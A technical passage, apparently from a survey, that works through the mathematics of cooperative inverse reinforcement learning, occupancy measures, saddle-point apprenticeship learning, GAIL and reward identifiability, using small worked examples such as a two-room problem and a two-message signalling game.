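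The robot learns less from expert demonstrations. In the same game, an expert who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, and an expert who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread. If the expert picks evenly among these options, a robot that sees the expert start with bread can raise the probability of a sandwich only from 50 to 60 per cent. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a robot paired with an expert demonstrator failed up to half of the time.

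Waiting is only one of several conventions that would work with these recipes. A human who wants a sandwich could just as well begin with bread, and the robot could then add the second piece. A robot that always makes meat and then bread can complete either dish, as long as the human supplies the rest. This plan fails only if a human who wants soup begins with bread, because the team then needs two tomatoes in the last round and the robot has to make one of them. The optimal pair does better here mainly because the human avoids this opening.

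*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives an example in which whether the human's action works as a signal depends entirely on how the robot interprets it. The human wants tomato soup, but the robot initially believes that the goal is a salad. On the second turn the human waits, regardless of which of two kinds of robot is helping. A robot that expects expert demonstrations doesn't infer that the human wants soup, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot infers that a human who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup.

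For four recipes and a noisy human with β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a robot that learned from an expert demonstrator. With a perfectly rational human the figures were 100 and 71 per cent, and with a very erratic one (β = 1) they were 29 and 24 per cent. The human and the robot both differ between the two conditions, so the improvement can't be credited to the robot's interpretation alone. The humans were simulated and followed the convention the robot had computed.

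That last condition matters because the recursion can have several fixed points. If a human can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, matching the colours is an equilibrium, but so is swapping them. A person who expects the colours to match will get the wrong object every time from a robot that has computed the swapped equilibrium.

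## How does learning a reward from a fixed demonstrator become a saddle-point problem?

The planners described so far know the reward for every θ and choose both policies. A robot that has only recordings of a person at work doesn't know what the person wants and cannot ask, and the recordings don't change in response to what it learns. Learning from such a fixed demonstrator is simpler than solving the CIRL game. It becomes a min-max problem that is linear in each side's variables if the learner represents a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair.

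### Where a policy spends its time

The occupancy measure of a policy, μ(s, a), is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's expected discounted reward, multiplied by the same factor, is then the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions.

A simple example has two rooms, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. Everyone starts in A and can either stay there or move to B. In B the only choice is to stay. A demonstrator who moves at once spends the first step in A, which has weight 0.1, and every later step in B. The demonstrator's measure μᴱ is therefore 0.1 on (A, move) and 0.9 on (B, stay). Someone who never moves has a measure of 1 on (A, stay).

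Many lists of shares belong to no policy at all. The time spent in a state has to equal the time that flows into it, either from the start or from other states. These are the Bellman flow constraints:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′), with μ(s, a) ≥ 0

where ν(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. For the two rooms they are

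μ(A, stay) + μ(A, move) = 0.1 + 0.9 μ(A, stay)

μ(B, stay) = 0.9 [μ(A, move) + μ(B, stay)]

Putting all the weight on (B, stay) breaks both, because nobody starts in B.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any μ that meets the constraints is the occupancy measure of a policy. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. An average of two valid measures is therefore also valid. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start to decide between moving at once and never moving. Its measure is 0.5 on (A, stay), 0.05 on (A, move) and 0.45 on (B, stay). Without the initial coin toss, a robot can produce the same measure by moving with probability 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, whenever it is in A.

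If p is the probability of moving, the share of time spent in B is 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p). This function is nonlinear in p, reaching 0.47 at p = 0.1 but only 0.82 at p = 0.5. The reward is, however, linear in the occupancy measure μ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, finding the best policy is a nonconvex problem in the policy's parameters but a linear program in occupancy measures.

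### Values as prices

The linear program for an ordinary decision problem is to maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the flow constraints. Linear programs come in pairs, and the partner of this one explains what the constraints cost. Give each state's constraint a multiplier u(s) and add it to the objective:

L(μ, u) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) + Σₛ u(s) [(1 − γ) ν(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) − Σₐ μ(s, a)]

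Collecting everything that multiplies μ(s, a) gives

L(μ, u) = (1 − γ) Σₛ ν(s) u(s) + Σ μ(s, a) [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′) − u(s)]

The learner maximises L over μ, and the multipliers minimise it. If a bracket were positive, the learner could raise L without limit by putting more and more weight on that action. The minimising side therefore has to keep

u(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

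for every action. The smallest u that satisfies all these inequalities meets the best action in each state with equality, and that is the Bellman equation for the optimal values. So the multipliers are the state values, on the usual scale without the factor 1 − γ.

If the reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, then u(B) = 10 and u(A) = 9. The brackets are 0 for (A, move) and (B, stay) and −0.9 for (A, stay), the one action an optimal policy avoids. Both programs have the value 0.9, which is 0.9 × 1 on the learner's side and 0.1 × 9 on the multipliers' side.

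In the same example, the multipliers enforce the constraints. A learner that put all its weight on (B, stay) would appear to earn 1 instead of 0.9, but the violated constraints add 9 × 0.1 to L and subtract 10 × 0.1 from it, which brings the total back to 0.9.

### When nobody states the reward

Now remove the reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the missing reward as the move of an opponent in a zero-sum game. The learner knows k basis rewards r₁, …, r_k. For a driver these might concern speed, the distance to other cars and the terrain. The true reward r_w is a weighted average of them, and the weights w are unknown. The learner looks for the measure that does best against the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

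v* = max over μ, min over w, of Σ (μ(s, a) − μᴱ(s, a)) r_w(s, a)

Copying the demonstrator gives 0, so v* is never negative. It is positive when the demonstrator does something that lowers its return under every basis reward. Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms waits one step before moving, and there are two basis rewards, the first for time in B and the second for making the move. The demonstrator's measure is 0.81 on (B, stay) and 0.09 on (A, move). A learner that moves at once has 0.09 more on the first and 0.01 more on the second, so it beats the demonstrator by at least 0.01 whatever the weights are.

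The first algorithm for this game worked in rounds. In each round, it solved the decision problem for the current weights, then raised the weights of the basis rewards on which the resulting policy did badly. It needs on the order of log k / (ε(1 − γ))² rounds to come within order ε of the guarantee, and each round solves a complete decision problem. Syed, Bowling and Schapire replaced the rounds with a single linear program. It maximises a margin B, subject to the flow constraints and the requirement that the learner beat the demonstrator by at least B on each basis reward. This program is only slightly larger than the one for an ordinary decision problem, and in gridworld tests Syed and colleagues found it up to two orders of magnitude faster than the round-based algorithm.

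A linear program with a constraint for every state is still too large for many problems. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, moved the flow constraints into the objective as well. In terms of rewards (their version uses costs, which reverses the signs), the result is

L(μ, u, w) = Σ (μ(s, a) − μᴱ(s, a)) × [r_w(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′) − u(s)]

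The learner chooses μ to maximize L, while u and w are chosen to minimize it. L is bilinear, meaning it is linear in μ when u and w are fixed, and linear in u and w together when μ is fixed. A solution is a saddle point, where changing μ alone cannot increase L and changing u and w alone cannot decrease it. If the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, the demonstrator's measure, the true values and the true weights together form a saddle point. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros also prove that the weights in solutions are exactly those for which the demonstrator is optimal.

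The opponent that chooses w represents the learner's ignorance of the reward, as a belief does for the planners of the previous section. It is not a player in the CIRL game, where the human and the robot earn the same reward. The problem is bilinear only because μᴱ is fixed data. If the human could also choose μᴱ, the objective would contain products of two unknown policies, so the two-player game needs separate treatment.

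### Seven lines of arithmetic

In the two rooms, let a step in A earn w and a step in B earn 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Let x be the learner's share of time in B, which can be anything from 0 to 0.9. Each x corresponds to one valid measure, so the flow constraints hold automatically and u drops out. What remains is

L = (1 − 2w)(x − 0.9)

A primal-dual method changes both variables a little at a time, moving x up the slope of L and w down it. With a step size of 0.25 the updates are

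x ← x + 0.25 (1 − 2w) and w ← w + 0.5 (x − 0.9)

Both use the old values, and a variable that leaves its range is reset to the nearest endpoint. The table starts from the poor guess that A is the better room.

| Step | Share of time in B (x) | Chance of moving when in A | Reward in A (w) | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.11 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.06 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
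| 2 | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

For two steps the learner moves towards room A, away from the demonstrator's behaviour, because the current reward favours A. Meanwhile the reward shifts towards room B, where the demonstrator spends more time than the learner does. Once B earns more than A, the learner moves towards B, and by step 6 it copies the demonstrator.

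The final policy doesn't depend on the starting point, but the final reward does, because every w from 0 to 1/2 belongs to a saddle point. Starting from x = 0.8 and w = 0.3, the method reaches x = 0.9 after one step and stops at w = 0.25. Starting from x = 0.9 and w = 0.5, it doesn't move, and the reward it returns is 0.5 in both rooms.

### How many steps, and how many demonstrations?

The steps in the table settle because x reaches its upper limit. When a saddle point lies inside both ranges, plain gradient steps can circle it. For the objective xy, with one side minimising and the other maximising, each simultaneous step of size η multiplies the distance to the saddle point by √(1 + η²), so the iterates spiral outwards. Their average can still converge, so guarantees in this field often concern the average of all iterates. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead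 studies the final iterate, in the related problem of maximising one reward subject to limits on other quantities. Written in terms of occupancy measures, that problem is a concave maximisation under linear constraints.

For large problems, Kamoutsi and colleagues write μ and u as combinations of a small number of features. Each iteration draws a few transitions from a simulator, estimates the slopes of L from them, and takes a step. The number of iterations needed to reach accuracy ε doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows in proportion to the number of features for μ and to 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), with a second term that matters when ε is large.

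The method also needs 8 ln(4k/δ)/ε² recorded demonstrations, each ln(2/ε)/(1 − γ) steps long, to be within ε with probability 1 − δ. With ten basis rewards, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that makes about 5,350 recordings of 30 steps each. Halving ε quadruples the number of recordings. Recording a person making coffee 5,000 times is impractical, though this is a worst-case bound and real problems may need far fewer.

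The guarantee also includes an error that more computation cannot remove, because the features may be unable to represent a good policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues concede that useful features for occupancy measures are hard to choose, and suggest building them from the occupancy measures of heuristic policies. They test the method on only one small problem, so the evidence for it is mostly theoretical.

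Another approach runs gradient descent on the multipliers alone and computes the occupancy measure from them at the end. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does this for games with very many similar players, each responding to the population as a whole. In this setting, the measure changes smoothly with the multipliers, so a convergence rate for the multipliers also gives one for the measure.

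### The reward as a multiplier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reach the same structure from the learner's side. They begin with a problem in which no reward appears:

maximise H(μ) subject to μ(s, a) = μᴱ(s, a) for every s and a

H is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. Only μᴱ satisfies the constraints, but the problem is still useful because each constraint's multiplier weights μ(s, a) − μᴱ(s, a) as a reward would. Solving the problem gives both a policy, from the measure, and a reward, from the multipliers. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the dual of matching occupancy measures.

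This explains why older IRL algorithms are slow. They fix a reward, solve the whole decision problem, adjust the reward and start again. In the language of optimisation this is dual ascent, which works well when the inner problem is cheap, and here the inner problem is reinforcement learning. (Single-loop likelihood methods avoid the cost by adjusting the reward before the policy is fully solved.)

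Exact matching is no use with real recordings in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most states and actions unvisited, and a learner that had to match the recorded shares would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise d(μ, μᴱ) − H(μ). The distance d depends on which rewards the method allows or discourages. If it allows every reward freely, d forces an exact match. If it allows only weighted averages of basis rewards, the problem becomes the one that Syed, Bowling and Schapire solved, with an entropy term added. If the class is so narrow that no reward in it explains the demonstrator, the learner can do at least as well as the demonstrator on every reward in the class and still behave quite differently.

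Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) falls between these extremes. A classifier D estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out, D is trained to maximise the average of log D over the demonstrator's data plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's, while the learner's policy is trained to minimise the same quantity. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates that the resulting distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

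At step 4 in the table, the learner's measure is about 0.31 on (A, stay), 0.07 on (A, move) and 0.63 on (B, stay). The best classifier is D = μᴱ/(μᴱ + μ), which equals 0 for (A, stay) and 0.59 for the other two. The learner treats −log(1 − D) as its reward, so it gets 0 for staying in A and 0.89 for the other two pairs, and it learns to move sooner. Once it matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere the demonstrator goes. At that point the classifier contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method because it doesn't recover the reward.

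Ho and Ermon report that the method outperformed competing methods at imitation by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks with many dimensions. With neural networks for the policy and the classifier, however, the min-max problem is no longer convex in the variables being minimized or concave in those being maximized, and the general convergence proof that Kamoutsi and colleagues cite guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

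### Why so many rewards fit

Any constant reward, including zero, fits every demonstrator. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) derives the complete set of rewards that fit. Part of the other freedom in choosing a reward comes from actions the demonstrator never takes, since lowering the reward for those actions does not affect the fit.

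Potential shaping also makes different rewards indistinguishable. It adds η(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) η(s′) to the reward, where η(s) can be any number for each state. The additions cancel along every path except for the first η, which no policy can influence. In the two rooms, if the original reward is 1 per step in B, setting η(A) = 0 and η(B) = −10 gives a new reward of 9 for moving from A to B and 0 afterwards. Every policy has the same value under both rewards, so a learner cannot distinguish them from any demonstration in these rooms, however long or varied.

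The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If somebody swaps the controls, so that "stay" leads from A to B and "move" leaves the robot in A, the robot with the original reward presses "stay" and goes to B. With the shaped reward, it presses "move" forever, collecting 9 each time, and never reaches B. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, under suitable regularity conditions, a learned reward works for all nearby transition rules and arbitrary safety limits if and only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant.

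A demonstrator's mistakes can help identify the reward. Suppose the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, so that better actions are more likely but never certain. The frequency of mistakes then shows how much better one action is than another. If rewards in the two rooms depend only on the room, a demonstrator who moves 90 per cent of the time must value a step in B at 2.55 more than a step in A, and one who moves 80 per cent of the time at 1.76 more. The zero reward no longer fits either of them, because it predicts moving only about one time in six. B offers no choices, so a demonstrator who values randomness tends to stay in A. With entropy and no safety constraints, the reward is determined up to potential shaping. This conclusion depends on knowing how noisy the demonstrator is, because the same behaviour could come from a careful person with weak preferences or a careless one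 with strong preferences.

Restricting the class of rewards can remove the remaining ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a gridworld of 36 cells with two safety constraints. One learner could place rewards only on the 20 boundary cells, a restriction that meets their condition for exact recovery. Another could place them anywhere. They then removed the constraints and measured how much reward each learned function lost. The restricted version lost 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the unrestricted one 0.0017. Learners that had ignored the constraints during training lost 0.29 and 0.59. All four learners had the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so sampling error did not contribute to these losses. The 0.0017 loss reflects ambiguity among the rewards that fit. The two larger losses arise because a learner that ignores the constraints has to explain their effect on the demonstrator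 through the reward, which distorts the reward.

### Choosing one reward from the set

If more than one reward fits the data, choosing between them requires another criterion. Zhu and colleagues revive a proposal from 2000, the convex IRL mentioned earlier. They require the demonstrated policy to be optimal, which gives a set of linear inequalities in the reward when the policy and the transition rule are known. Among the rewards that satisfy these inequalities, they choose one that maximises the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the next best one, minus λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

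In the two rooms, with rewards between 0 and 1, the inequality requires the reward in B to be at least as large as the reward in A, and the margin is the difference between them. For any λ below 1, the solution is a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. For any λ above 1, it is 0 in both. Zhu and colleagues derive this critical value of λ for the general problem and search for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest nontrivial reward.

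On a 16 × 16 grid, their solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same up to scale), and its optimal policy agreed with the demonstrator's in 94 per cent of states. Since the inequalities make the demonstrator's policy optimal, the other 6 per cent are probably ties between equally good actions. In a second test, an agent chased a target that jumped around a 48 × 48 grid. The method found all 48 target locations from 2,022 actions in under half a second in total, although it was given the times at which the target moved.

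These results are quick to compute and reproducible, but the two criteria reflect the analyst's preferences. A person who mildly prefers B and one who desperately wants to be there behave identically in the two rooms, so convex IRL returns the same reward for both.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, make the analyst's opinion an explicit input. Inverse optimisation asks which objective would make an observed decision optimal. Their method takes a rough guess at the reward and looks for the fitting reward closest to it. Because real demonstrators are rarely optimal, the final version minimises

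α × (squared distance from the guess) + (the demonstrator's shortfall under the reward)

The shortfall is the gap between the best achievable value and the demonstrator's. This is again a convex-concave min-max problem. At α = 0, it reduces to the kind Kamoutsi and colleagues solved, with a broader class of rewards.

In the two-room example, a guess of w = 0.1 already fits, so the method keeps it. A guess of w = 0.7 wrongly makes A the better room. The nearest fitting reward is w = 0.5, which makes the rooms equally good and is the least informative reward in the set. With α = 3, the method instead chooses w = 0.6, which is outside the set and implies that the demonstrator made a mistake by leaving A.

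In Junca and Leiva's gridworld, the guess marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals. Moderate values of α gave cost maps that showed the main obstacles more clearly, while the policy stayed close to the one learned without a guess. When α was too large, obstacles that the demonstrations rarely touched disappeared from the cost map. The guess also makes the bound on the number of iterations grow with the cube of the number of states, rather than only slightly faster than the number of states.

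A regulariser, meaning a penalty on the reward, can have a less visible effect of the same kind. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that if the penalty is strongly convex, the distance between the learned reward and the reward at the saddle point is at most a constant times the mismatch in occupancy measures. The learned reward therefore converges to the saddle-point reward as imitation improves. But the proof also implies that the saddle-point reward is the one that minimises the penalty. If the penalty is the squared size of the reward, that is the zero reward, so convergence to a single reward is not evidence that the reward describes the demonstrator.

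The set grows again if we don't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same kind of shortfall, defined on occupancy measures. In the two rooms, the shortfall is zero for w up to 1/2 and 0.9(2w − 1) beyond it. Allowing a shortfall of up to 0.09 therefore admits every w up to 0.55.

### A policy or a reward?

Because of the duality, a learner can use the same demonstrations either to obtain a policy by matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure or to recover a reward and plan with it.

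| | Match the measure | Recover the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Linear for weighted averages of basis rewards; lost in GAIL with neural networks | Linear constraints for Zhu and colleagues when the policy is known; most other IRL methods are nonconvex |
| Size | One variable per state and action, or one per feature; GAIL handles high-dimensional control | One reward per state; grids of up to 48 × 48 in Zhu and colleagues' tests |
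| Sampling | A number of recordings of order 1/ε² for Kamoutsi and colleagues | The full policy, or segments of it, for Zhu and colleagues; samples from the demonstrator's measure for Junca and Leiva |
| Result | A policy, sometimes with a reward as a by-product | A reward, which still needs a planner |
| New dynamics | The policy may stop making sense | The robot can plan again, reliably only if it knows the reward up to a constant |

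If a robot will act in the same situation as the demonstrator, with the same controls, matching the demonstrator's behavior is usually the better choice, and the ambiguity of the reward does no harm. A robot in a CIRL game is seldom in that position. It often has different actions from the human, and its goal may be, for example, to get coffee for the person rather than to drink it. It therefore needs the reward, and which reward it chooses among those that fit the demonstrations affects what it does.

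For example, when the expert makes two staples in the office game with paperclips and staples, a robot with a belief over θ averages over every value from 0 to 1/2 and makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average. A saddle-point method may return any θ in that range. If it returns 1/2, the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50. A robot that prepares for the worst θ also makes the mixed batch, because 90 staples would be worth only 45 if θ were 1/2.

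## Can the two-player game be optimised directly over occupancy measures?

The planner of a CIRL game chooses both the human's policy and the robot's, whereas a learner with a fixed demonstrator takes the human's policy as given. The objective J, which both players maximise, therefore contains products of their probabilities. J is linear in a joint occupancy measure for both players, but the robot's action may depend on θ only through what the robot has seen. This constraint makes the set of possible measures non-convex, so the problem is not an ordinary linear program.

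### A game with two messages

Even a very small CIRL game shows the difficulty. The reward parameter θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The human sees θ and sends message a or message b. The robot sees the message and picks action 1 or action 2. Both players receive a reward of 1 if the action matches θ and 0 otherwise. The messages don't directly affect the reward and have no meaning of their own.

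Four probabilities describe a policy pair. The human sends a with probability p₁ when θ is 1 and p₂ when θ is 2. The robot picks action 1 with probability q_a after message a and q_b after message b. If θ is 1, the team succeeds with probability p₁q_a + (1 − p₁)q_b. If θ is 2, the robot has to avoid action 1, and the team succeeds with probability 1 − p₂q_a − (1 − p₂)q_b. The average of the two is

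J = 1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)(q_a − q_b)/2

Writing u for p₁ − p₂ and v for q_a − q_b gives

J = 1/2 + uv/2

Here u is the difference in how often the human sends a under the two values of θ, and v is the difference in how often the robot picks action 1 after the two messages. Both lie between −1 and 1. The team always succeeds if u = v = 1, where a stands for 1, or if u = v = −1, where b stands for 1. If the human uses one convention and the robot the other, the team always fails. If either player ignores its information, J is 1/2.

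J is linear in u when v is fixed, and linear in v when u is fixed. As a function of both, it is a saddle that rises from the centre, u = v = 0, towards two opposite corners and falls towards the other two. The objective in the two-room example, (1 − 2w)(x − 0.9), has the same shape, but it is minimised over one variable and maximised over the other, so the two sides balance at the saddle point. In the message game both players maximise J, so the solutions are at the corners, and the centre is worth only 1/2. Gradient ascent that starts exactly at the centre stays there.

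### The average of two perfect conventions

The occupancy measure of this one-round game gives the probability of each combination of θ, message and action. The table shows it for the two perfect conventions, their average, and the policies derived from that average.

| θ, message, action | a stands for 1 | b stands for 1 | Average | Policies read off from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
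| 1, b, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2, a, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2, b, 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| each of the four mismatches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The average puts all its weight on combinations where the action matches θ, so it scores 1. Dividing as in the single-agent case turns the average into policies. The human then sends message a with probability 1/2 whether θ is 1 or 2, and the robot picks each action with probability 1/2 after either message. So u and v are both 0, and the policies score 1/2.

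The two-room example did not have this problem. A robot that tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to move could produce the same measure by randomising at every step, because it sees everything its action depends on. In the averaged measure of the message game, the robot's action after message a is 1 whenever θ is 1 and 2 whenever θ is 2, which is impossible for a robot that sees only the message.

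The information constraint can be written as an equation. After any message m, the robot must choose between its actions in the same proportion for both values of θ, so

μ(1, m, 1) × μ(2, m, 2) = μ(1, m, 2) × μ(2, m, 1)

For the averaged measure and message a, the left side of the equation is 1/16 and the right side is 0, so the average violates it. Both perfect conventions satisfy the equation, so the set of feasible measures is not convex. The Bellman flow constraints are linear in μ, but this equation is quadratic.

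In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2016) study such sets for teams in general. They show that the sets are convex for a small class of teams with a "classical" information structure, in which each decision-maker knows everything the earlier ones knew, but usually not for other teams. A CIRL game is outside that class because the robot acts on the human's message without knowing θ. Yüksel and Saldi also explain that in a convex team problem, it may be enough to find policies that no member can improve alone, and gradient methods may converge to the optimum. In the message game, neither player can improve on u = v = 0 alone, but that pair has half the value of the best one.

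### What multipliers can and cannot do

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures to prove that a single-agent constrained problem has the same value as its dual, the min-max problem over multipliers. However, *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that constrained problems with several agents can have a strictly positive duality gap.

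The message game has such a gap if the human is allowed to send message a at most half of the time under either value of θ. Both p₁ and p₂ are then at most 1/2, so |u| is at most 1/2. The team's maximum J is 3/4, achieved for example with p₁ = 1/2, p₂ = 0 and v = 1.

The dual problem replaces the two limits with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, neither of them negative, and looks for

min over λ₁ and λ₂, max over policies, of J + λ₁(1/2 − p₁) + λ₂(1/2 − p₂)

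If a stands for 1, then p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and the expression equals 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/2. If b stands for 1, it equals 1 + (λ₁ − λ₂)/2. One of these is at least 1 for any multipliers, so the maximum is never below 1, and it equals 1 when λ₁ = λ₂ = 0. The dual value is therefore 1, although no permitted pair of policies earns more than 3/4. A primal-dual algorithm that converges to this value finds the average of the two conventions, which the players cannot carry out separately.

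### Three ways to restore a linear program

If we drop the information constraint and let the robot see θ, the two players act like one agent who controls both of them and sees everything. A linear program with one variable for each combination of state, θ and pair of actions then finds the best plan. Its feasible plans include every policy pair in which the robot cannot see θ, so its optimal value is an upper bound on J.

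How tight the bound is depends on how well the human can signal. In the message game, the bound is 1 and the optimal pair reaches it. In the office game, the bound is 69.28, just above the optimal 69.27. But if the human in the message game had only one message, the bound would still be 1, while the robot could only guess and earn 1/2. The plan that the linear program returns is also of little direct use, because the robot's actions in it depend on something the robot cannot see. The bound is more useful as a check on other methods. If one of them finds a policy pair whose value is close to the bound, little improvement is possible.

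If both players see the same coin toss before the game starts, they can agree that a stands for 1 after heads and b stands for 1 after tails. The averaged measure is then feasible, and so is every other average of feasible measures, so the set becomes convex. The optimal value doesn't change, because the average of several values of J is never higher than the highest of them. Yüksel and Saldi prove related results for much more general teams: the corners of the enlarged set are deterministic policies, and common randomness does not improve the performance of static teams, where nobody's action affects what another member sees. The coin can raise the optimal value only if there are additional constraints. For example, when the human may send a at most half of the time under each θ, a shared coin raises the best value from 3/4 to 1 and closes the duality gap.

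The difficulty with this repair is the number of corners. With N values of θ, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions, a one-round game has

M_H^N × M_A^M_H

deterministic policy pairs, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count them. In the message game, there are 16, which produce 12 different measures because the robot's reply to a message that the human never sends has no effect. With ten values of θ and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. A linear program with one variable per corner is exact but far too large.

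A shorter usable description of the same set is unlikely to exist. If we could always find a short list of linear inequalities for it efficiently, we could solve every one-round game in polynomial time, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved impossible unless RP = NP. Their own algorithm is approximate and uses the games' submodularity instead.

The coordinator from the dynamic programming methods is also a source of shared randomness. If it tosses a coin to choose which decision rule to prescribe, the robot knows which rule the human is using and interprets the message correctly. Occupancy measures for the coordinator, which record beliefs and prescriptions, therefore form a convex set. However, the linear program needs variables for every belief that can arise and every decision rule that the coordinator can prescribe.

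*Fixing the human.* If the human's policy is given, only the robot's probabilities remain unknown. In a game with several steps, however, J still contains products of the robot's own probabilities, such as the chance of its first action times the chance of its second. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, remove these products with the sequence form, a device from game theory. A history is a sequence of a player's own actions and observations, and its weight x(h) is the product of the probabilities with which the player chose those actions. The weights obey linear rules. The weights of the possible first actions add up to one. After any history h and any new observation, the weights of the possible continuations add up to x(h):

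x(h) = Σₐ x(h, o, a) for every observation o

The expected reward is linear in the weights of the full-length histories, so the robot's best response is the solution of a linear program. In the message game, suppose the human sends a with probability 0.8 when θ is 1 and 0.2 when θ is 2. The program is to maximise

0.4 x(a, 1) + 0.1 x(a, 2) + 0.1 x(b, 1) + 0.4 x(b, 2)

where x(a, 1) and x(a, 2) add up to one, and so do x(b, 1) and x(b, 2). The solution is to answer a with 1 and b with 2, and the value is 0.8.

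This program is far smaller than a list of the robot's plans. In a game where each player has three actions and the robot observes only the human's actions, the robot has 1.2 × 10¹⁹ four-step plans but only 2,460 histories of up to four steps. The number of histories still grows exponentially, reaching about 1.3 billion at ten steps. The human's policy also limits the value, as in the office game. For a given u, the best response in the message game is worth 1/2 + |u|/2.

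### Keeping the product

Both players can use the sequence form at once. Let x stand for the weights of the human's histories, with a separate set for each θ, and y for the weights of the robot's. Each set obeys its own linear rules, and J is a sum of terms that contain one entry of x and one of y. The result is a bilinear program:

maximise xᵀCy subject to linear constraints on x and separate linear constraints on y

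The matrix C contains the rewards and the probabilities of chance events. In *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, Petrik and Zilberstein (2014) show that a wide range of two-agent planning problems can be written as bilinear programs. Solving a bilinear program is NP-complete, and for a general Dec-POMDP the program is exponentially larger than the original problem.

Alternating best responses needs only one linear program per step here, and Petrik and Zilberstein report that it often works well but tends to stop at a suboptimal solution. Their own algorithm also solves linear programs for one player at a time, but it keeps track of how far the best pair found so far could be from the optimum. It uses the best-response function

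g(y) = max over x of xᵀCy

which gives the value of a robot policy when the human responds to it as well as possible. This function is the highest of many straight lines or planes, so it is convex. Between two points where the algorithm has calculated g, the true value cannot be above the straight line that joins them. Nor can it be below the value of any human policy that the algorithm has already found. The algorithm looks for the region where these upper and lower limits are furthest apart, computes a best response there, and splits the region. It stops when the remaining gap is small enough.

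In the message game, g depends only on v, and its graph, g(v) = 1/2 + |v|/2, is V-shaped. The algorithm would first evaluate the two ends, v = −1 and v = 1, and find that g equals 1 at both. The line between them is flat at height 1, so no robot policy can do better, and the algorithm can stop with a proof of optimality.

This example is easy partly because two probabilities describe the robot's policy, but only their difference matters. The algorithm's worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that matter. Petrik and Zilberstein therefore developed a procedure that finds and removes directions in which changing y has little or no effect on the interaction.

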